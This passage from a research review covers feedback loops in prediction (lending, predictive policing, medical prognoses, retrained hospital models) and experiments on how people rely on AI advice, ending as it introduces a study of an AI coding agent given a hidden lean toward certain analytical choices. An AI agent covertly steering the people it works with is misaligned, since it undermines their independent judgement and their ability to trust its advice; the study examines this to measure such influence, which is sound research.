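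Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending, with 100,000 applicants in each and credit scores based on American data. Their method ended closer to the full-information solution than the alternatives they tried, including training on accepted applicants only. But the main simulation assumed that the lender knows the limit on how fast repayment rates can change between similar people. A lender can't learn this limit from accepted cases, because two populations may repay identically above the threshold and differently below it. In a further test, the researchers estimated the limit from 2,000 applicants accepted at random and got 0.287, when the true value was 0.15. With this estimate, the model ended further from the stable solution, at a distance of 0.363 instead of 0.212, but its average loss rose by only 0.001.

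The lender in the paper always follows the score. If loan officers sometimes departed from it and lent to applicants below the threshold, the lender would have outcomes for those applicants, and the correction would not have to rely on assumptions in their place.

### Patrols and recorded crime

A lender that refuses a group stops collecting data on it. A police force that sends its patrols to one neighbourhood keeps adding to that neighbourhood's crime record, which can lead it to send more patrols there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses an urn model, a standard device in probability theory, to analyse software that allocates patrols based on recorded crime.

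The urn holds balls of two colours, one for neighbourhood A and one for neighbourhood B. The balls represent recorded crimes. Each day has three steps:

1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back.
2. A patrol goes to the neighbourhood with that colour.
3. If the patrol discovers a crime, someone adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 60 per cent of its days in A and 50 per cent of its days in B. Records that reflected these rates would have 6 balls for A to every 5 for B, so A's share would be 54.5 per cent.

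If the urn starts with equal numbers, A gains 0.30 balls on an average day and B gains 0.25, so A's share of the balls rises. When it reaches the correct 54.5 per cent, patrols visit A more often than B, and A gets 59 per cent of the new balls. Because A always gets a larger share of the new balls than of the balls already in the urn, its share keeps rising towards 100 per cent, and B ends up with almost no patrols despite having only modestly less crime.

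If the two neighbourhoods have the same rate of discovery, both continue to receive patrols, and A's share settles at a level that depends on the starting numbers and on luck in the early draws. With 6 balls for A and 4 for B at the start, A's final share averages 60 per cent but is often 15 points higher or lower. An initial imbalance in the records therefore tends to persist even when there is no difference in crime.

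Ensign and colleagues correct this by counting a smaller fraction of the discoveries from places that patrols visit often. When a patrol discovers a crime in A, the police add a ball with a probability equal to B's share of the urn. For a crime in B, the probability is A's share. If A has 80 per cent of the balls, they count a fifth of the crimes discovered in A and four-fifths of those discovered in B. A then gains 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096 balls on an average day, and B gains 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.080. The ratio is 6 to 5 whatever A's share, so that share moves back to 54.5 per cent. The police can do this by filtering the data they feed in, without changing the software.

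Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the records contained only such reports, patrols would not affect them, and the software would estimate the rates at which people report crime. These may differ from the true crime rates if, say, residents of one neighbourhood trust the police less. When the records also include crimes that patrols find, residents' reports reduce the distortion but don't remove it. If residents report an average of 0.6 crimes a day in A and 0.5 in B, A's share settles at about 57 per cent. With a tenth as many reports, it settles at about 73 per cent.

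The urn model assumes that police always go where the software sends them, and the runaway result depends on this assumption. If a dispatcher ignored the draw on one day in ten and tossed a coin instead, A's share of recorded crime would settle at about 80 per cent. The share would be 59 per cent if the dispatcher tossed a coin every other day, and 54.5 per cent if they did so every day. A dispatcher who ignored the software but relied on the same records would recreate the loop.

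The runaway result also requires patrols to discover crime at the same rate however often they visit. If patrols deterred crime in A, or found less on each return, A's advantage would shrink as patrols there increased, and they might never concentrate there completely. The model is best read as an explanation of how records can mislead, since it does not measure what any police force did. The same mechanism can arise outside policing. Officials who check only the benefit claims that a risk model selects, as happened in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, will find errors only in those claims.

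### Prognoses that come true because doctors act on them

The lender's and the patrols' records could mislead without anyone's behaviour changing, but a prognosis can also change the outcome itself, because it may determine who gets treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients needless side effects, so it decides to treat only those likely to live for at least six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so under the new rule they get no radiotherapy. But their tumours respond better to radiation, so these are the patients the treatment helps.

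In an invented example, five of ten patients have slow-growing tumours and five have fast-growing ones. In the slow group, four patients would survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, two would survive that long if all five had radiotherapy, and one would if none did. The model predicts survival for the slow group and death for the fast group.

| | Slow tumours: survivors | Fast tumours: survivors | Correct predictions | AUC |
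|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 0.71 |
| After: only slow tumours treated | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of how well a model separates two kinds of patient. Here it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises because following the rule caused the death of a patient for whom the model had predicted death.

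If the doctors ignored the model and treated everyone, six patients would survive instead of five, and the model would look less accurate. Each patient with a fast tumour whose doctor follows the rule has a 20 per cent chance of surviving instead of 40, so the harm grows as more doctors rely on the model. The hospital could have achieved its aim safely by withholding radiotherapy from the slow group.

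Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for two groups of patients and a treatment that the hospital previously gave to everyone or to no one. If the treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group, a rule that reserves it for the group with the better prognosis never lowers the model's AUC. This holds however well the model performed beforehand. Good results in a validation study therefore cannot show that the rule will help patients. In numerical experiments with ordinary treatment effects, the rule could also harm patients while the AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1.

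A falling AUC may also be a sign that a model is helping patients. Suppose that, among ten other untreated patients, three of the five at high risk have a heart attack, as does one of the five at low risk. A hospital then starts to give the high-risk group a preventive drug, and only one of that group has a heart attack. The AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.50, the value for random guessing. If a manager withdrew the model because of this fall, two more patients would have heart attacks. If doctors had ignored the predictions from the start, the AUC would have stayed at 0.71 and no patient would have benefited.

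In this simplified setting, one can tell harm from benefit by combining the change in AUC with the previous treatment policy. The table restates the cases that van Amsterdam and colleagues list.

| New rule | Treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a poor prognosis | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
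| Treat patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The table would be risky to use in a real hospital. It leaves out cases where outcomes don't change. It also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that all patients were treated the same way before.

Hospitals also check a model's calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 40 per cent of the patients it gives a 40 per cent chance of surviving will survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has been useless for treatment decisions, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where this made no difference. In the cancer example, the model gives patients with fast tumours a 40 per cent chance of surviving, and their survival drops to 20 per cent.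 A calibration check would flag this, but it would also flag the success with the heart drug, where the model estimated a 60 per cent risk of a heart attack and only 20 per cent of patients had one.

The direction of the gap does help here, since survival was lower than predicted in one case and heart attacks were rarer in the other. But this compares outcomes before and after the change, and something else may have changed in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend randomised trials in which only some care-givers have access to the model.

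### Hospital models updated after use

None of these harms required retraining. A new model fitted to the cancer hospital's records would estimate 20 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, giving doctors still more reason to withhold treatment. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated repeated updates of this kind using the records of 31,269 intensive care patients in Boston, about 10 per cent of whom had died.

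In the simulation, a model predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and the clinician trusts it, the patient gets palliative care instead of treatment, and the recorded outcome changes from survival to death. A setting called the trust level determines how often this happens. Wrong predictions of survival don't change the outcome, because the researchers assumed those patients would die even with treatment. After each batch of patients, the researchers updated the model and reset the threshold above which it predicts death. They aimed for a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of survivors the model predicts will die.

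A simplified version shows why this fails. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with treatment, and the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of them, or 20 per cent. If clinicians trust every prediction and withhold treatment, all 180 die. The records then contain 720 survivors and no false positives. To return to its target false positive rate of 20 per cent, the hospital lowers the threshold until the model predicts death for 144 of those 720. Among the next 1,000 patients, the model predicts death for 324 of the 900 who would survive with treatment, or 36 per cent. After another update the figure is 49 per cent, and it keeps rising towards 100.

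If clinicians trust the model less, the same process stops early. If they accept half of the wrong predictions, the false positive rate levels off at 33 per cent. If they accept a quarter, it levels off at 25 per cent. If they ignore the model, it stays at 20 per cent, because nobody's outcome changes. These figures assume that the model always ranks patients in the same order and that the hospital uses only its latest records to set the threshold.

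Adam and colleagues found the same pattern in the real patient data. With full trust, the false positive rate on unaltered test cases kept growing as they updated a simple statistical model, while its AUC remained stable. The AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, so the shifting threshold did not affect it. They also report that scepticism among clinicians greatly reduced the effect. The false positive rate rose fastest when they updated the model on only the newest batch, and most slowly when they included the original training data. Refitting to the past year alone, which earlier research had recommended after a change of record-keeping system, was among the worst options.

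The usual purpose of updating a model is to reflect changes in patients and treatment. In a comparison that followed the hospital's records over two decades, a model updated on unaltered outcomes did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. Once the predictions could alter the outcomes, the model that was never updated did better. The simulation probably overstates the speed of the decline, because real clinicians examine their patients and not everyone who receives palliative care by mistake will die.

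Retraining can also damage a model whose advice helps patients. Vaid and co-workers simulated this with 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. OR Manager (2023), a trade publication for operating room managers, lists three scenarios: retraining a model after use, building a new model after another is already in use, and running two models at once.

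An invented hospital illustrates the first of these. Each year it sees 100 patients with a certain set of warning signs. Without early treatment, 60 of them would develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Early treatment prevents two-thirds of these cases. The model alerts doctors when the estimated risk is at least 30 per cent.

If doctors act on every alert, only 20 patients develop sepsis. A model retrained on that year's records puts the risk at 20 per cent and issues no alerts, so 60 patients develop sepsis the next year. Retraining on those records brings the alerts back. Cases then alternate between 20 and 60 a year, an average of 40. If doctors acted on a random half of the alerts, there would be 40 cases every year, and the retrained model would continue to issue alerts. If they ignored all the alerts, the model's estimate would stay correct at 60 per cent, and 60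 patients would develop sepsis every year. The best result, 20 cases every year, occurs when doctors act on every alert and the hospital does not retrain the model.

In simulations by Vaid and co-workers, a model's performance fell severely after retraining, even when doctors had used it fairly little and its use had prevented few bad outcomes. In the second scenario, using one model affects a later model for a different condition. As University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains, sepsis can lead to death, so a model that helps to prevent sepsis also alters the data for any later model that predicts death. When two models are in use at once, doctors who act on one can alter the outcomes that the other predicts.

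A hospital might avoid the confusion by recording who received treatment because of an alert and separately estimating the risk with and without treatment. But if doctors act on every alert, no patients with these warning signs go untreated, so the hospital cannot estimate what would happen to such patients without treatment.

When clinicians rely only partly on a model, its predictions can still be checked against the outcomes of untreated patients, but those patients may differ from the treated ones. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, examine the policy of checking a model only on patients who received no preventive treatment. These patients are disproportionately those for whom the model predicted a low risk. If clinicians come to trust the model more, the mix of untreated patients changes,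 and a hospital may get a false alarm about a model that works as well as before.

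## Experiments on whether people decide better with AI

The models of feedback loops all depend on how people respond to advice, such as how many wrong suggestions doctors accept or how much weight sellers give to a published estimate. Researchers can measure this for single decisions by giving people advice on questions with known answers, and they have run hundreds of these experiments. On average, people decide better with AI than without it, but people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone.

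### Better than people, worse than the best

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper distinguishes augmentation, where people with AI do better than people alone, from synergy, where the two together do better than either alone.

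Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the difference. Both used the same set-up, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |

People did better with the AI's help in both tasks, but they outperformed the AI alone only in the bird task. In the hotel review task, they would have done better by copying the AI every time.

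Other experiments measured speed or quality instead of accuracy. To put all the results on one scale, Vaccaro and her co-authors used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If unaided people score 70 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI score 75, *g* is about 0.5.

In October 2026 the same researchers published a second meta-analysis, of generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images). It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

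| | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The 2026 estimate for synergy comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Its interval overlaps with the earlier one, so it doesn't show that synergy has become rarer. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the better of the human and AI averages is chosen after the results are in, and it may be higher partly by chance. This bias is small when one is clearly better.

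These averages combine experiments with very different results. In all four comparisons, an estimated 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in results (the I² statistic) reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a particular hospital or office.

In the 2024 data, when people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54) but still better than people alone. Combining people and AI led to a loss on tasks with a fixed set of options (−0.27) and a gain on tasks in which people created something (0.19), though the gain could be due to chance. In the 2026 data, AI again helped people more when it was the stronger of the two. Gains were also larger when the AI gave explanations or took over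 part of the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues describe these patterns as exploratory because experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others too.

AI agents did almost all the work for the second meta-analysis. They collected 15,495 records by following citations, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the papers, and extracted the data. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, as did an agent built on another company's model. That agent agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers acknowledge that this agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because different models can make similar errors.

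The main results held without the outliers, although augmentation fell to 0.45 and synergy moved to −0.20. But the benefit over people alone tended to be larger in smaller experiments, so its average may be somewhat too high.

### How a combination loses to its better member

On the hotel reviews, the AI alone was right about 73 in every 100, and people with its advice were right about 69. So for every 100 reviews, people must have rejected correct advice 4 more times than they corrected wrong advice. With the birds, they corrected wrong advice 17 more times in every 100 than they rejected correct advice.

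When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they have underrelied on it on balance, rejecting too much good advice relative to the bad advice they corrected. Doing worse than people alone indicates overreliance, because the advice caused more errors than it corrected. Both can occur in the same experiment, since the two comparisons use different baselines.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when advice about it is wrong. This would explain why the results for birds and reviews differed, but the experiments they pooled did not test it directly.

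### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also misjudge how much the advice adds to what they already know. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have heart failure or asthma before anyone examines her. A doctor then puts the odds of heart failure at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, and a model gives the same odds. If the two estimates rest on independent evidence, multiplying the odds gives 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If both rest on the same evidence, such as swollen ankles, the odds are still 3 to 1. A doctor who multiplies them anyway will overestimate the chance of heart failure, an error called correlation neglect.

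In this case the mistake changes the doctor's confidence but not her diagnosis. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, similarly describes a radiologist who thinks a wrong diagnosis has been verified because the AI agrees with it. In a feedback loop, such confidence may itself cause harm, because a doctor who feels 90 per cent sure has less reason to order the scan that would reveal the error.

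Correlation neglect can also reverse a decision. Suppose a patient's swollen ankles favour heart failure by 3 to 1, but the doctor also hears a wheeze that favours asthma by 5 to 1. Her own odds are then 5 to 3 for asthma. The model's only input is the swelling, so its odds of 3 to 1 for heart failure add no new evidence. If she multiplies them by her own odds, she gets 9 to 5 for heart failure and changes a sound diagnosis because she has counted the swelling twice.

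### When advice helps, harms or should replace the person

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) developed a general model of this problem in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In the model, a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the person and the AI each have some of the separate cues that make up the evidence. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. It was 1 in the example with the wheeze.

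A person who ignores the overlap combines the two opinions by adding the logarithms of their odds:

log odds = own log odds + β × AI's log odds.

The weight β equals 1 for someone who takes the AI's odds at face value, and is lower for someone who discounts them. Kong and colleagues call it trust, but it describes what people do with advice, so it is closer to reliance. The full model also includes the person's awareness of the overlap, from 0 (complete neglect) to 1 (full awareness). A person with full awareness and a weight of 1 never does worse than either source alone. If someone using the AI does worse than the better source would alone, the cause must therefore be how they use the advice.

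Let *R* be the total strength of the AI's cues divided by the total strength of the person's. For someone who ignores the overlap, advice does harm if

*R* < (β + 2λ − 2)/β,

and the AI alone does better than the combination if

*R* > [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ).

Between these two thresholds, the combination is best. The table applies the formulas to a person who is right 75 per cent of the time without advice. The percentages in its last three columns are the AI's own accuracy.

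| Overlap | Weight β | Advice harms | Combination is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | Never | Up to 95% | Above 95% |
| 10% | 0.5 | Never | Up to 88% | Above 88% |
| 50% | 1 | Never | Up to 80% | Above 80% |
| 50% | 0.5 | Never | Up to 79% | Above 79% |
| 90% | 1 | Below 73% | 73% to 76% | Above 76% |
| 90% | 0.5 | Below 70% | 70% to 76% | Above 76% |

As the overlap grows, the range in which the combination is best shrinks from both ends. Discounting the advice protects people from a weak, redundant AI but also reduces what they gain from a strong one. Kong and colleagues therefore argue that a weight of 1 is not always the right target for people who neglect the overlap.

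In this example, with an overlap of 90 per cent and full weight, the most damaging AI is right 64 per cent of the time and lowers the person's accuracy only from 75 to 74 per cent. An AI no better than a coin toss would do less damage because its odds would stay close to even, so a more capable AI can make people less accurate.

The model describes a single decision, but its results suggest what might happen if a loop increased the overlap. With full weight, a person who is right 75 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time are together right 85 per cent of the time when the overlap is 10 per cent, but only 80 per cent of the time when it is 50 per cent. Even someone who allowed perfectly for the larger overlap would be right only 81 per cent of the time, because the AI has less to add. An AI trained on its users' own decisions, like the one in the invented clinic,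 would probably have a high overlap from the start.

To find out which range applies, an organisation has to measure the accuracy of its staff, its AI and the two together against the ground truth, which the invented clinic doesn't have.

### How much weight people give to a chatbot

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the part they used, workers answered alone and said how confident they were, then answered again after seeing a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, all from cases where the AI recommended a definite option.

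The workers' accuracy rose from 61 to 82 per cent with AI. Workers who used GPT-4o were right 85.1 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4o's recommendations, which were right 88.4 per cent of the time. Workers who used Llama were right 79.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than Llama's recommendations at 78.7 per cent, but that difference could be due to chance.

Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave GPT-4o's advice 0.285 of the weight a rational user would. The weight applies to the logarithm of the odds, so advice that deserves odds of 9 to 1 has the same effect as odds of just under 2 to 1. Workers still followed the AI's recommendation in 70 per cent of the cases where it differed from their first answer.

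To see what better-calibrated trust might achieve, the researchers simulated a rule that chose between the worker's first answer and the AI's using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92 per cent of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, almost to the level of GPT-4o alone. With Llama it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong, which the rule couldn't do.

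Part of what looks like undertrust may be missing information, because Kong and colleagues calculated the AI's accuracy on each question from up to 50 separate answers, while the workers saw only one response and never learned that figure. A researcher interviewed by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy similarly noted that generative AI has no natural benchmark for how far a rational person should revise a belief. The estimated weight also ranges from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how one treats questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong, though this is still far below 1.

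ChatBench is less informative about correlation neglect. The data rule out complete neglect, but workers' estimated awareness of the overlap is about 0.3 with one method and 1 with another. The researchers' preferred estimates of the overlap are only 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama, so workers had little shared evidence to count twice.

### Radiologists and an AI that reads the same X-ray

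The overlap should be larger when a person and an AI look at the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from real patients. They saw each case with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They reported a probability for each condition and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

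Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. The specialists had not seen the AI's predictions. Their verdict is independent of the AI and of the radiologists it advised, but it would include any error that all five shared.

The AI, an academic system trained on about 224,000 X-rays, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, but their accuracy did not improve on average. They were more accurate when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

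The average includes both gains and losses, because the predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers was one in which radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.87 to their own, and treated the two as independent.

Underweighting the AI's predictions could not have caused the harm alone. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough will change a decision only when a perfect reasoner would change it too. But treating a prediction as independent of what the radiologist has already seen can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10 per cent of patients, and a radiologist sees a shadow that would usually lead the AI to predict 50 per cent. If the AI predicts 30 per cent, the radiologist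 has reason to lower their estimate. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will raise it instead, because 30 per cent is higher than the 10 per cent base rate.

Agarwal and colleagues grouped the assessments by the effect this kind of mistake should have on them. The last column gives the observed change in error when radiologists saw the AI's prediction. Error is the gap between the reported probability and the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

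| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, evidence not overstated | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Right direction, evidence overstated | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost exactly cancel out, which explains the lack of an average effect. The researchers had not registered this model in advance. The AI also gave probabilities for a few conditions instead of conversing, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. Still, the two studies used different methods and very different participants, and both found that people gave AI evidence roughly a quarter of the weight it deserved.

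### Is overreliance the main fault?

These findings seem to contradict the concern about automation bias. If people give advice too little weight, urging them to be more sceptical could make their decisions worse. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a similar result from an online fact-checking experiment, in which people responded too little to an AI's predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

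But overreliance can still be common when the average weight is low. The ChatBench figures let us count how many of people's final answers were right after correct advice and after incorrect advice.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with right advice | 1,025 | 818 |
| Final answer wrong | 89 (9%) | 66 (8%) |
| Cases with wrong advice | 135 | 221 |
| Final answer wrong | 84 (62%) | 147 (67%) |

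People seldom answered wrongly after right advice and usually answered wrongly after wrong advice. With GPT-4o, errors after right advice were about as common as errors after wrong advice, but only because its advice was right so often. With Llama, errors after wrong advice were more than twice as common as errors after right advice. Not all errors after wrong advice were overreliance, since some people would have answered wrongly anyway. The balance between overreliance and underreliance therefore depends on the AI's accuracy as well as on people's habits. It also depends on the experiment's design. Underreliance means rejecting right advice, so it cannot occur on questions where the experiment deliberately gives wrong advice.

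Rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice also have different consequences in a feedback loop. Retraining may average out the scattered errors of people who reject right advice, but not the model's own errors that people accept. Relying more on GPT-4o would have made people's answers in ChatBench more accurate, but if those answers became training data, fewer of them would contain anything independent of the model. People may also make less effort, as they did in the fact-checking experiment when the AI was confident.

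The ChatBench rates give a rough illustration of the earlier formula for a model retrained on advised decisions. People answered correctly in 38 per cent of cases where GPT-4o's advice was wrong, and incorrectly in 9 per cent of cases where it was right. If both rates stayed the same in every round, accuracy would fall from 85 per cent to 83 in the next round and level off at about 81, still far above the 61 per cent that people in the whole sample reached without help. Llama's rates lead to almost the same level.

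None of these experiments shows that the rates would stay the same. The AI systems in ChatBench and the radiology experiment did not learn from participants' decisions, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not establish effects on learning or skill retention. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an earlier model of correlation neglect, leaves repeated interaction to future work.

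Some of the radiologists returned for four sessions and saw the same patients again. But Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks between sessions so that earlier predictions would not influence later answers, and they found no sign that they had. This design allowed a clean comparison of decisions with and without AI by removing, as far as possible, the influence that could create a feedback loop in the user's own judgement.

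## Experiments with wrong or slanted advice

In ChatBench and the radiology experiment, the AI's mistakes arose naturally, and many were probably on cases that were hard for people too. Other researchers decide in advance where the advice will be wrong, or which option it will favour, and compare people who receive different advice. This isolates the effect of the advice, but it can't show how often such advice occurs in ordinary use.

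### Doctors trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and co-workers, reports an experiment with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half got unaltered recommendations.

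Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. Their rubric covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those who received partly wrong advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with partly wrong advice.

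These averages include the three cases in which both groups got the same advice. If the whole loss of accuracy came from the other three, the physicians who saw the planted errors gave the right leading diagnosis in about 62 per cent of those cases. The workers in ChatBench were right only 38 per cent of the time after wrong advice from GPT-4o. But this comparison is rough, because a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own.

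No group in the trial worked without AI, so the difference between the groups combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of the correct advice that the other group had. If unaided physicians would also have been right in 62 per cent of those three cases, the planted errors only deprived physicians of help. Both groups also received the training, which may have reduced the effect but did not remove it.

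### Questions that the AI gets wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, including some without AI, and let everyone decline to answer. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, and the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In most of the experiments, participants could request the model's answer to each question, but in the last one it appeared automatically.

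When no money was at stake, participants without AI declined to answer between 17 and 44 per cent of the questions, depending on the experiment. With AI, they declined only 1 to 6 per cent. The effect was just as large when the advice appeared without being requested.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing if they declined to answer. The table shows the results, as percentages of questions, for the experiment with 843 people in which participants requested the advice and saw a reminder of the payments with every question. The last column is the remainder.

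| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| AI, no payment | 2 | 11 | 87 |
| No AI, payment | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| AI, payment | 8 | 16 | 76 |

People answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, so they must have missed some that they would have got right unaided. When money was at stake, participants lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

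Payment only partly reversed the effects of AI. Among people with AI, it raised the share of declined questions from 2 to 8 per cent, still far below the 32 per cent among people with neither AI nor payment. The share of right answers rose by about a third of the amount it had fallen with AI. Participants who stood to lose money also requested advice less often, for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. None of the three experiments confirmed Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that payment would do less to make people decline questions when AI was available. The sums were small, and larger ones might have had more effect.

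Confidence ratings from another of the experiments help explain why people kept answering. Without AI or payment, participants rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and were right 28 per cent of the time. With AI, they rated it at 75.9 and were right 10 per cent of the time. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone with more than an even chance of being right. When money was at stake, people with AI still rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. If these ratings roughly reflect how likely they thought they were to be right, answering was sensible given what they believed, but they badly overestimated their chances.

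Participants stopped saying "I don't know" even though the advice gave them almost no knowledge, so learning the right answers cannot explain the change. But it was not necessarily unreasonable of them to expect a right answer, since nobody told them that the questions were a trap, and chatbots answer many film questions correctly. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others. Whether people would decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually right, or on subjects other than films, remains untested.

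These results are consistent with the finding that people give AI advice about a quarter of the weight it deserves, because even heavily discounted advice can settle a question on which someone has no firm view, such as the one about the turtle. At the weight that Kong and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o, advice that deserves 90 per cent confidence can overturn any first answer that a person holds with less than about 65 per cent confidence on a two-option question.

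In a feedback loop, an "I don't know" is useful because, unlike a confident wrong answer, it marks a case that needs checking. A doctor in the invented clinic who wrote "uncertain" might order a heart scan, and the vendor could leave the case out of the training data until the result arrived.

### Analysts and an agent with a hidden lean

Film questions have right answers, but much professional work involves choosing between options that experts could reasonably defend. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a paper the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far an AI agent influences such choices. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) evaluated a programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can write and run an analysis as well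 as give advice.

The programme was a subsidised advisory service that farms could choose to join. The analysts had to estimate its effect on productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. On the way to an estimate, each analyst had to make four decisions:

- **Outcome.** They could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs.
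- **Comparison.** They could compare the farms' results while adjusting for differences between farms, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how results changed over time in the two groups.
- **Coverage.** They could estimate the effect for all the cooperative's farms or only for those that had joined the programme.
- **Weighting.** They had to choose between two ways of weighting the data.

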